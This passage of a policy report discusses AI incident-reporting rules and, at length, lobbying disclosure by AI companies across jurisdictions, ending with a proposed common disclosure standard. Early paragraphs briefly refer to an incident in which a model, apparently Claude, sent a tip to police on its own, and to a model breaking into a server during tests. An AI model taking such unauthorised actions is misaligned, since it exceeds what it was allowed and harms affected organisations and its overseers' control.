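- the reasons it qualifies
- a short and plain description
- whether it involved a model in internal use

California's codified law, as reproduced by CounselStack, lists the same four items. A company could write a notice covering them in an hour and correct it later, since both states allow amended reports. The OECD's longer form would suit a full report some weeks afterwards.

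But every deadline in these laws starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a company that reads its logs slowly gets more time. In the Philadelphia case, a 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by six days at most, while the tip had been in Anthropic's logs for more than ten weeks. A summit text should require developers to check the records of any test on live websites within, say, seven days. Combined with New York's deadline, this would have given the police a warning by 28 July.

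Such a duty would go considerably further than the Paris Call, whose signatories only recognised the value of better incident reporting. It would take developers some staff time or computing power, but a company that can send a model to random websites should have the resources to check what the model did there.

### Who receives the report?

An incident in one country may involve a developer in another. If Claude had sent its tip to the police in Nairobi, for example, California's Office of Emergency Services would have been a poor source of information about it. The simplest arrangement would be for each country to have one contact point. The developer would notify its home government, which would pass the notice to any country affected, much as states do under the nuclear notification convention. Countries could add a shared database later.

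American law would complicate sharing incident reports with other countries. California allows its officials to pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. New York's law uses a looser phrase, "other governmental entities". In practice, most reports about American models would reach other countries through the federal government, and the present administration opposes global governance of AI.

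Both states can nevertheless let a developer meet their incident rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter requirements. If the federal government issued a summit's incident notice as guidance, the two states could accept it without Congress passing a law. A developer could then use one form for all three governments, though New York would still require its own copy. A summit declaration alone would not be enough, because only federal documents qualify.

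### New York University's proposed annexes

Governments that prefer to work through the UN could start from the outline in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), which proposes a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes. Camelli and de Mooij work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Norway paid for the brief and later helped to launch the Call for Control.

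Annex I would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, developed with regulators and the UN's scientific panel. It would include shared risk categories, basic transparency requirements and "disclosure thresholds", the points at which a developer would have to disclose what it knows. A threshold could be a capability, as in companies' own frameworks, or an event, such as an unauthorised action on someone else's server. Annex V would set minimum standards for documents and disclosure, with templates that countries could use to recognise each other's rules.

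These two annexes complement each other. With common thresholds, developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco would have to disclose at the same point, and mutual recognition would save them from filing a separate report in every country. Camelli and de Mooij also want rules that are compatible without being identical, which makes their plan easier to accept than a single global law.

The proposal is not ready for an emergency summit, however. The brief only outlines an agreement, and its expected timetable has the work running through the first two Global Dialogues, the second of which is in May 2027. It calls for governments to negotiate the annexes but describes the Dialogue itself as a "non-negotiating format", so some other body would have to adopt the result. At most, a hurried summit could agree a first disclosure threshold and send it to the Dialogue for comment.

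### Trade secrets

Companies have a good reason to keep some safety information private. A detailed account of how a model broke into a server may teach others to do it. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and the organisations had also asked it to. California's legislators gave a similar reason for exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, writing that publication could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

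The drawback is that the public learns very little. New York will publish its first anonymised totals in 2028, so people may wait a year to read about an incident from January 2027, and even then they won't learn which company was responsible. Other developers could miss the warning too. A better rule would keep the technical details confidential until the affected organisation has fixed the weakness, and then require a short public account that names the developer.

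The trade-secret objection is weak against the four-item incident notice, which requires no model weights, training data or research methods. It is stronger against detailed model reports and the proposal on AI-assisted research. California and New York already have a workable compromise for published safety documents. A developer may black out trade secrets, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. An inspector can later check whether the secrecy was justified.

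AI developers can also keep secrets from compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. At the Seoul summit, Robert Trager of Oxford University argued for an international system in which both would report. He gave the example of a developer that splits a model's training between countries to escape regulation. Such a developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations at a data centre in one country and 5 × 10^25 in another. The total would exceed California's threshold, but neither provider would see a model above it.

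The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) lists answers to the confidentiality problem. Providers would report only metadata where possible, so a government might learn that a customer had used 20,000 chips for 60 days but not what it was training. They could also use privacy-preserving techniques and build on the methods they already use to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. This should satisfy most customers, but it would be less reassuring to a company whose rivals could guess its plans from how much computing it uses.

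### National security

National security is harder to deal with, because governments themselves want the secrecy. Trager accepted that a reporting system might need exceptions for it. Existing laws have such exceptions. California and New York exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

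A summit text would probably have to accept similar exceptions, or the United States and China would not consider it. But a broad exception could exclude the most dangerous incidents from reporting, since the models that armed forces and intelligence agencies use may be among the most capable. A fault in a commercial model that a military also uses may affect millions of other users, and the developer can usually describe it without mentioning the military customer.

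Governments could limit the exception by copying the American rule on redactions. A state that withheld an incident report would still have to notify the other contact points that it was doing so, with the date and a general reason. The notice would contain very little information, and a government determined to hide an incident could fail to send it. But it would give other states grounds to ask questions, and a state that kept invoking the exception would find it harder to pretend that nothing was going wrong.

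## How much AI lobbying is disclosed today, and what stays hidden?

Anyone can look up what an AI company spent on lobbying the American federal government in a given quarter, but usually not what the company asked for. Canada publishes the dates of lobbyists' meetings with ministers, Germany publishes some of the papers lobbyists submit, and Britain names the clients of consultant lobbyists. China and India have no lobbying register. Lobbying registers also leave out the much larger sums that AI companies and their investors spend on American elections, and most of what companies tell governments at AI summits.

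### What AI companies spent in 2026

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington between July and September 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Companies that mainly make AI models or chips spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same three months, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026).

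Second-quarter figures allow a company-by-company comparison. Most of the figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's figure comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, and most of the 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

| Company | April to June 2026 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
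| Meta | $5.99 million | $26.29 million in 2025 |
| Google | $3.57 million | $13.10 million in 2025 (as Alphabet) |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | $9.36 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | $3.1 million in 2025 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $4.9 million in 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $0.77 million in April to June 2025 |

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. It had an urgent reason to lobby after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it in June and its models went offline. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said Anthropic was concentrating on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, energy and infrastructure. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought the industry was trying to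 deter regulation as much as to win government support.

### Why the totals disagree

POGO's third-quarter total of $7.5 million is probably too high. POGO reported a 23% rise from the second quarter, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports for that quarter add up to only about $4.4 million. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts the same companies' third-quarter total at nearly $6 million.

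Double counting could explain the gap. When a company hires a lobbying firm, both file reports, and the company's total should already include the firm's fee. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, an online database, therefore uses the larger of the two figures for each organisation and year. It puts total US federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion. Adding the firms' fees to the organisations' own figures would give $6.16 billion, over $800 million too much.

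Readers can also undercount lobbying spending when related organizations report it separately. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company reported $620,000 and its nonprofit parent reported another $150,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Counting only the first report would miss almost a fifth of the total.

Daily averages also need care because they depend on which days are counted. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that eight technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for every day that Congress sat. Averaged over all calendar days, that is about $199,000 a day.

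A bigger problem is that none of these company totals measures AI lobbying alone. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety and privacy, and an American report gives one sum for all subjects. Analysts have tried two ways around this:

- **Lobbying firms' income.** Firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year, according to Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. This leaves out companies' own staff.
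- **The number of lobbyists.** The campaign group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, as Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, reported. On LegiList's count of lobbyists, that would be over 3,500 people. But a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

Many of these lobbyists work for companies and groups that don't build AI. The Recording Industry Association of America, which has copyrights to protect, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Totals for "AI lobbying" therefore include money spent lobbying against AI companies.

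### What American companies must report

Companies file these figures under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one paid contact with a senior official for a client and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company that employs such a person must register within 45 days if its lobbying costs more than $16,000 a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in quarterly income from any one client.

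The time test leaves out some influential people. If an AI company's chief scientist spends six days of a quarter persuading senators to weaken a testing rule, that is about 10% of the scientist's time, so the scientist's name will not appear in the register. If the company has registered because of its other staff, it must still include the cost of those six days in its total.

Each quarter, the company reports its lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, the names of its lobbyists, and the specific issues they worked on. If the lobbying concerned a bill, the company must give the bill's number and say which part interested it. It doesn't have to say which officials it met, when, what wording it proposed, or even whether it supported the bill.

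The Act also leaves out several kinds of influence:

- **Career officials.** Contacts with most permanent civil servants do not count as lobbying contacts. A company could spend weeks discussing test methods with a government expert who drafts standards and report none of those conversations, as long as they did not support lobbying of more senior people.
- **Trade associations.** An association must name a member that pays it more than $5,000 a quarter towards lobbying and helps direct the work. It doesn't have to name members that only pay their dues.
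- **Advertising.** If a company pays for advertisements urging voters to call their representatives, it can leave the media fees out of its total.
- **State lobbying.** States keep their own registers. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), when the legislature had already passed the RAISE Act but the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it.

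The last two exclusions do not apply to every company. Some may instead use definitions from tax law, which require them to include state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies with identical activities can therefore report different totals, so a reader comparing them needs to check which method each used.

Most of what lobbyists report seems to be accurate. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports. But about 22% of reports may have omitted a lobbyist's earlier government job, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points.

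GAO's auditors check people who filed a report but do not look for those who should have registered and never did. Enforcement is light. The law allows fines of up to $200,000 and, for corrupt violations, five years in prison. Prosecutors received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the reports in about 46% of those cases. Officials did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025.

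### The rules elsewhere

The OECD has recommended transparency in lobbying since 2010, but its members still collect very different information. The table gives the main rules.

| Jurisdiction | Who must register | When the duty starts | How often they report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists | $3,500 per client or $16,000 in-house each quarter, plus the 20% time test | Quarterly | $200,000; five years in prison if corrupt |
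| European Union | Anyone who wants certain kinds of access, such as a meeting with a commissioner | No minimum sum or time | Yearly | Removal and a ban of up to two years; no fine |
| Britain | Consultants only | A paid, personal approach to a minister or a department's top official, by a business registered for value added tax | Quarterly | £7,500 civil penalty, or prosecution |
| Canada | Consultants, companies and other organisations | Any paid work for consultants; eight hours in four weeks for an organisation's staff | Monthly for meetings | C$200,000 and two years in prison |
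| Germany | Most organisations and individuals that lobby the federal parliament or government | Regular or permanent lobbying, work for a client, or more than 30 contacts in three months | Yearly for money, more often for bills and papers | €50,000 |
| France | Companies, associations and consultants | Lobbying as a main activity, or at least ten approaches in a year | Yearly | €15,000 and a year in prison |
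| China | Nobody | No register | Never | None |
| India | Nobody | No register | Never | None |

The EU's Transparency Register is formally voluntary, but unregistered lobbyists cannot meet commissioners. Registered companies report their yearly lobbying spending as a range and list the EU laws they try to influence. Commissioners have published their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, and all Commission managers have had to do so since January 2025. Members of the European Parliament must also publish meetings that concern their parliamentary work. Disclosure is weakest in the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws. If a company lobbies a French or German minister to change the EU's AI Act, only that country's rules determine what must be made public.

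Britain's register is the narrowest of the six. The Transparency of Lobbying Act 2014 covers consultants but exempts a company's own staff, who do most of a large AI developer's lobbying. Consultants list their clients but not their fees or the subjects they discussed. Government departments publish ministers' meetings each quarter, with a description that may be as brief as "to discuss AI".

Canada's register is strongest on meetings. By the 15th of each month, lobbyists must report the conversations they arranged with ministers and other senior officials the month before, giving the date, subject and officials' names. The rules for in-house staff tightened in January 2026, when the threshold for registering fell from about 32 hours of lobbying in four weeks to eight. But companies don't have to disclose what they spend. They also don't have to report a conversation about a bill if the minister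 asked to talk, which is a serious gap when governments are eager to hear from AI companies.

German lobbyists have had to register since 2022, and since March 2024 they must name the bills they want to influence and upload their main position papers. No other jurisdiction on this list requires this. But the company initially decides which papers count as main ones, so an email proposing a replacement clause may never reach the register. The register also does not list meetings. Ministries must say in a draft law's explanatory notes whether lobbyists contributed substantially to it.

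France requires companies to describe the subject of their lobbying, the type of decision they wanted to influence and the kind of official they approached, but they do not give the official's name or the date. They file within three months of the end of their financial year, by which time parliament may have passed the law they lobbied on.

The Chinese and Indian governments often publish draft rules for public comment, and Indians can request official documents under the Right to Information Act. A member of the Indian parliament proposed a lobbying disclosure law in 2013, but parliament never passed it. In China, companies influence policy through industry associations, standards committees and direct contact with officials, and have no general duty to disclose any of it.

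### One company, one bill, eight jurisdictions

Suppose an AI company wants a bill to exempt models built on a model already on sale. Between January and March it spends $412,000 on its own lobbyists and $60,000 on a consultant. It also pays dues to a trade association, which spends $15,000 of them on lobbying. On 10 January its chief executive meets the minister responsible at the company's request and hands over a two-page paper containing the exemption. The consultant approaches the same minister a week later.

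In the United States, the company would add the three sums to get $487,000 and report $490,000. The consultant would report the same $60,000 separately. By 20 April a reader could find both reports, the bill number and the names of the lobbyists. The company would name the department but not the minister, and the chief executive would appear only if lobbying took up at least a fifth of their time.

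The next table shows what the public would learn if the same thing happened in each place. The EU entry uses a commissioner instead of a minister.

| Jurisdiction | The money | The consultant | The meeting | The bill and the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $490,000 for the quarter | Client, fee and lobbyists' names | Only that the company contacted the department | Bill number and issue; not the position or the wording |
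| European Union | A band for the year | Client and a band for the fee | Date, commissioner and subject, within two weeks | The law; not the wording |
| Britain | Nothing | Client's name | Minister, company and a brief purpose, some months later | Nothing, unless the stated purpose mentions it |
| Canada | Nothing | Client and subject | Date, minister and subject, by 15 February | The bill; not the wording |
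| Germany | A €10,000 band for the year | Client and a band for the fee | Nothing | The bill, and the paper if it counts as a main position paper |
| France | A band for the year | Client's name and a band for income | The ministry and kind of official, up to 15 months later | The subject, in the company's own words |
| China | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| India | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

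The French delay is calculated for a company whose financial year matches the calendar year, so a meeting on 10 January would appear by the end of March the following year.

Only Germany might publish the exemption itself, but it would not disclose that the chief executive had met the minister. Canada would disclose the meeting but not the money or the paper. The trade association's role would be hard to trace in any of the countries. The association might report its own lobbying on the same bill, but readers usually wouldn't learn that this company had asked for it, because members' dues pay for many activities.

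A journalist could compare the filings of a company operating in all eight places and give the public more information than any one register does. Someone who found the company's position paper in Berlin could reasonably guess what it was saying in Ottawa, but the guess could be wrong because companies may ask different governments for different things.

### Campaign money and think tanks

American companies can also influence AI law by spending on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to campaign groups before the November 2026 elections. That is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, though the $180 million comes from more donors and covers a longer period, so the comparison is loose.

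Some of this money went to super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the names in a different database from the lobbying reports. Other groups can spend on politics without naming their donors, so voters who see their ads may never learn that an AI investor paid for them.

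A campaign group can affect a bill without contacting any legislator. In 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Other legislators could easily conclude that they would face an expensive election if they sponsored a similar bill. Leading the Future's stated aim is a single national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. That is a legitimate aim, but spending against a bill's sponsor pressures other legislators whether or not they share it.

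Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Disclosure matters for money that supports regulation too, since rules that Anthropic supports might also burden its competitors.

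Think tanks are harder to classify. A company or a wealthy donor can fund research that supports its preferred policy, and the researchers can brief officials as independent experts. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND, a large American research organisation, had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic. RAND also helped shape the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND replied that its purpose was to do research and share it with policymakers. Nothing in this account shows that the donor dictated the advice, and officials had good reason to consult people who knew the subject.

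American lobbying rules would not normally reveal such a grant, because publishing research is not lobbying. The EU's rules are somewhat better. A think tank that joins the EU register must name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million could still leave out a company that gave it €400,000, because that is only 8% of the budget.

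### Company access to the summits

AI companies have taken part in the summits from the start. The British government published a list of participants for the Bletchley Park summit that included about 40 companies and industry bodies. More than 100 civil society groups and experts signed an open letter complaining that the event had shut out the people AI affected most. On the evening the summit ended, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, on stage in London.

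Companies have a stronger case for attending a summit than for taking part in most lawmaking. They hold the models that governments want to test, and only they can promise to change how they develop those models. Governments could not have obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments without them. But an executive who comes to make a promise can also use the trip to argue against a law. A list of participants doesn't show whether that happened, whom the executive met in private, or whether the company commented on a draft declaration.

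Lobbying registers barely cover AI summits. Each register covers lobbying of its own government's officials, so an American company that lobbied the Kenyan delegation in New Delhi would not have to report it in Washington. The host's rules matter most because the host usually controls the draft text. India had no lobbying disclosure rules when it hosted in February 2026, and Switzerland, the next host, has no general federal lobbying register. Switzerland has promised that sponsors will have no influence, but the promise does not cover companies that attend without sponsoring.

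There can be little public record even when executives meet their own government, as they did on 29 September 2026 to sign the White House accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two AI safety bills through Congress. The timing doesn't show that the executives asked for this, and the lobbying reports can't settle whether they did. If a company did lobby the president that day, it would have to include the cost in its reported total and list the White House as a place it had contacted, but it would not have to describe the conversation.

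### Cases where a text changed

The clearest example comes from California, where Anthropic wrote to legislators in July 2024 about SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm from their models. The company asked them to drop a proposed regulator and bar the state from suing developers before harm had occurred. It argued that the science was too immature for detailed rules and that the threat of liability would encourage companies to find good methods themselves. The following month, legislators removed the regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said the changes reflected Anthropic's proposals, though the company did not get everything it wanted.

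Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed it, saying that the federal government should set such rules, and Newsom vetoed it in September. People could follow the bargaining because Anthropic's letters were public and Wiener discussed the changes openly. California's lobbying reports would have shown which companies lobbied on the bill and what they paid, but not what changes each one wanted.

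In Europe, a journalist had to request documents that showed how OpenAI lobbied on the AI Act. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that the Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The version that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not put them in that category. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request and had continued to support the EU's aim of safe AI. Other companies and some governments also opposed the high-risk label, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the outcome. Its success was also only partial, because the final Act created separate duties for general-purpose models.

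Nvidia's case is less clear. In October 2025 the US Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defence bill. The measure would have required makers of advanced chips to offer them to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia said it addressed a problem that did not exist and would restrict competition worldwide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and senators in Washington in early December, and a few days later Congress published a final bill without the measure. Nvidia's spending on lobbying in 2025 was about seven times its 2024 level, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But White House officials also opposed the measure, and Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported it. Lobbying reports show who lobbied on the defence bill, but not whether Huang's visit changed anyone's mind.

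In the spring of 2025, large technology companies lobbied for a provision in President Trump's budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. They argued that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules. Anthropic also reported lobbying on the bill's AI provisions, but Amodei publicly opposed the ban. Companies on opposite sides could therefore report their lobbying in almost the same words. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which gave the companies part of what they wanted.

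In China, outsiders can sometimes see that a text changed but not who influenced the change. In April 2023, the government published draft rules on generative AI that would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. In the version it adopted in July, it instead asked them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted research that they did not offer to the public. Chinese companies had an obvious interest in both changes, but officials may have decided on them independently or after hearing from academics, since the government had invited public comments. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a lobbying register or a published set of responses.

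## What would a common standard for disclosing AI lobbying contain?

A common standard would have to settle who reports, which contacts they report, how soon, and in what form. Two existing texts cover most of this. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) updates a 2010 text. The campaign groups Transparency International, Access Info Europe, Sunlight Foundation and Open Knowledge drew up the other, *International Standards for Lobbying Regulation* (2015). Neither text is binding or deals specifically with AI lobbying.

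The OECD asks governments to publish who is lobbying and for whom, which officials they target, what they want, and any documents they hand over. It also asks for a "footprint" for each public decision, a record of everyone who tried to influence it and what they submitted. The civil society text contains 38 standards and is more exact about the register. It lists eleven kinds of information, including spending, sources of funding, political contributions and a lobbyist's earlier public posts.

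Most countries collect much less. The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* examined 29 national registers. All of them require a name, but only 12 require lobbyists to identify the law they want to influence, and only seven require financial information. Still, a non-binding text can shape national law. Austria, Chile, the EU, France and Ireland told the OECD that they had used its recommendation as a source for their own rules, according to its *Recommendation of the Council*.

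The OECD text is too broad for a summit to adopt whole. Access Info Europe (2022) noted in its comments on the draft that the OECD had gone "well beyond lobbying" into campaign finance, company ownership and whistleblower protection. Governments could agree more quickly on what a single record should contain.

### Who has to report?

The standard should cover lobbying by companies' own staff as well as by hired consultants. Britain's register covers only consultants, and McKay found that it included less than 4% of the groups in ministers' published meeting records over the same four quarters.

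A common standard should also cover non-profit organisations that lobby. UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs, counts charities, think tanks, universities and religious groups as possible lobbyists. All of these except perhaps religious groups are active in AI policy, and some depend on donors with a stake in the outcome.

The two models differ on individuals. The OECD exempts people acting "in a strictly personal capacity". The campaign groups' 2015 standards also exempt citizens' private affairs, unless the economic interest is large enough to compromise the public interest. If an investor with $2 billion in AI shares calls a minister about a liability bill, the investor could claim the OECD's exemption but would probably have to report under the 2015 standards, which are better on this point.

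One objection to any duty to report is that people have a right to petition their government without asking permission. Both texts recognise that right. A register that only records contacts leaves people free to make them, but a ban on unregistered people speaking to officials does not. The penalty for failing to register should therefore be a fine and never a loss of access. American courts would also look at the standard's scope. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law only after reading it narrowly, as covering mainly direct contact with Congress. Four years later it ruled that a civil rights group did not have to hand over its membership list. A standard that made campaigners name their ordinary supporters would therefore be hard to defend in the United States, and it would be a bad idea in other countries too.

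Governments could also turn a register against their critics. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) is attractive as a model because it requires far more disclosure than domestic lobbyists must make. People lobbying for foreign clients must register within ten days, file their contracts and describe their political activities every six months (POGO, 2017). But an essay from the Center on Law, Ethics and National Security (2026) at Duke University calls the law vague and overbroad, and argues that its enforcement endangers civil society. Offenders risk up to five years in prison. Georgia's parliament adopted a near copy of FARA in 2025, a year after it had ordered groups with more than 20% foreign funding to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power.

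An AI standard could copy FARA's detailed filings without its definition of a foreign agent. A digital rights group in Nairobi with a grant from a European foundation should report because it met a minister about an AI bill, not because of the grant, and it should file the same form as a Kenyan company. The word "agent" should not appear on the form. Even with these safeguards, a government could still harass its critics, but it could not claim that the international standard required this.

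### Which contacts count?

The 2015 standards cover any direct or indirect communication meant to influence a public decision. The OECD also includes efforts to persuade the media or the public. For a first agreement, governments could require disclosure only of meetings, calls and written messages that reach ministers, legislators, their advisers, and the officials who draft laws or technical standards. They should include conversations that an official requested, which Canada leaves out.

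A lobbying disclosure standard for AI needs one exception that neither text provides, for the test results and incident reports that developers send to public institutes. A developer that emails the results of a cybersecurity test to a government evaluator is giving evidence. If it adds that the results show why parliament should raise the computing threshold in a bill, that sentence is lobbying and the developer should report it, which it could do without publishing the results.

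A common standard would need to cover summits explicitly, because national registers barely do. The OECD recommendation applies to people who advise delegations to intergovernmental meetings, an addition that Transparency International's *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council* welcomed. Under the common standard, a company that asked the Kenyan delegation in Geneva to change a draft declaration would report the contact to Kenya's register, as it would for a meeting in Nairobi.

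### What makes it AI lobbying?

Classifying lobbying by subject works better than counting everything that AI companies lobby on. A lobbying contact would count if it concerned rules for developing, selling or using AI, or for the chips, data and electricity that developers need. Counting by company is simpler, but it would include those companies' lobbying on other subjects and miss AI lobbying by other industries.

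Existing forms make it hard to identify AI lobbying. American lobbyists sort their work into 79 general areas, such as taxation, health and aviation, and an AI bill could fall under several of them. The standard could add a short list of shared codes, for example testing, incident reporting, liability, copyright, export controls and data centres. Spending is harder to divide by subject. If a company spends $600,000 in a quarter and estimates that 45% of the work concerned AI, it would report $270,000 and explain how it made the estimate. The figure would be approximate, but more useful than a total covering every subject.

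Critics could fairly ask why AI lobbying deserves its own rule when drug and oil companies also influence laws that affect millions of people. Research on registers favours general rules. *Mapping and Analysing Lobbying Registers* (Katsaitis, 2024), a review of 16 registers for International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, found that broad definitions gave a fuller picture of lobbying. The practical reason to start with AI is that many governments are writing their first AI laws at the same time, and a few companies are lobbying most of them. A subject-based rule is also less discriminatory than it sounds, since it would apply equally to developers, film studios, trade unions and safety charities. Countries with a general register could add the AI fields to it. Countries without one could extend the format to other subjects later, though some governments might use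 the AI rule as an excuse not to.

### Thresholds and deadlines

A threshold based on working time is easy to avoid. *Lobbying Moves into the Shadows* (2013) quotes a researcher who said the American 20% test rests "largely on the honor system". Contacts are much easier to count. The standard could require an organisation to register once it had three arranged contacts with covered officials in a quarter, or spent more than $10,000 on AI lobbying. It could require developers of frontier models to report from the first contact.

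These numbers are only illustrative, but rules like these could protect small groups. A charity with two employees and one meeting would file nothing. If it had four meetings and each record took 20 minutes, it would spend 80 minutes a quarter on the forms. A large developer with 150 contacts would spend 50 hours, which it could manage. The OECD and the campaign groups both call for proportionate rules, and the 2015 standards let filers report spending in bands, so they don't have to itemize small expenses such as taxis.

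The 2015 standards set quarterly reports as the minimum and prefer publication close to real time. Quarterly reports are too slow for a bill that moves quickly. If a company lobbied on a bill on 10 January and a committee voted on it on 20 February, the American report would come two months after the vote, while the Canadian one would give opponents five days to respond. Monthly reports of contacts and quarterly reports of money would be a sensible compromise.

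### One company, one code

AI companies lobby through subsidiaries with different names, so a reader searching several registers needs to know which entries belong to the same group. The 2015 standards call for a unique identifier for each lobbyist and organisation, but not for one shared across countries. Countries could adopt the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators already use. The G20 backed it after the 2008 crisis, when regulators struggled to trace the many companies in the Lehman Brothers group. Each subsidiary has its own code, and the public database usually links it to its parent. Small charities could use their national registration numbers instead.

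The code would not necessarily reveal who owns a company. According to the OECD, the share of its members with a working public register of companies' real owners fell from 42% in 2022 to 17% in 2025, largely because the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave everyone access. A shell company could have a valid code and a hidden owner, so the lobbying record should include a separate entry for who is paying.

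Governments would also have to publish the data in a form that software can read. Only 11 countries let users search and filter their registers by criteria such as company and law, and several still publish PDF files. The registers would need a standard date format, because 04/05/2027 means April 5 in the United States and May 4 in Britain. If they also used standard currency codes and the same field names, a journalist could combine ten registers in an afternoon.

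Katsaitis found little formal coordination between lobbying registers, but he did not think coordination required a standard model. Exchanging expertise would be easier than adopting a standard model, but it would not let anyone compare companies' requests across borders. Countries can also share a record format while keeping different lobbying laws.

### Who checks?

Both texts call for an independent body with the power to investigate, and the 2015 standards add spot audits. Only 14 countries told the OECD that their supervisor had opened at least one investigation in the latest full year.

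The simplest way to check companies' reports is to make officials report too. Katsaitis recommends this, and 12 countries already publish ministers' diaries. Suppose a company reports 12 meetings with a ministry, the ministry reports 15 with the company, and 11 of them match. The supervisor then has five meetings to ask about, one that only the company reported and four that only the ministry did. Comparing reports would not catch a private dinner that neither side reported, so the supervisor would still need tips from insiders and the power to demand documents.

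### A sample record

Every detail in the following record is invented, including the bill and the company, Corvane AI. The last column shows whether each item belongs in a minimal standard or only in a full one.

| Field | Invented entry | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Corvane AI Canada, a subsidiary of Corvane AI | Minimal |
| Identifier | A 20-character code for each of the two companies | Minimal |
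| On whose behalf | Its own | Minimal |
| Date and form | 12 May 2027; a meeting at the company's request | Minimal |
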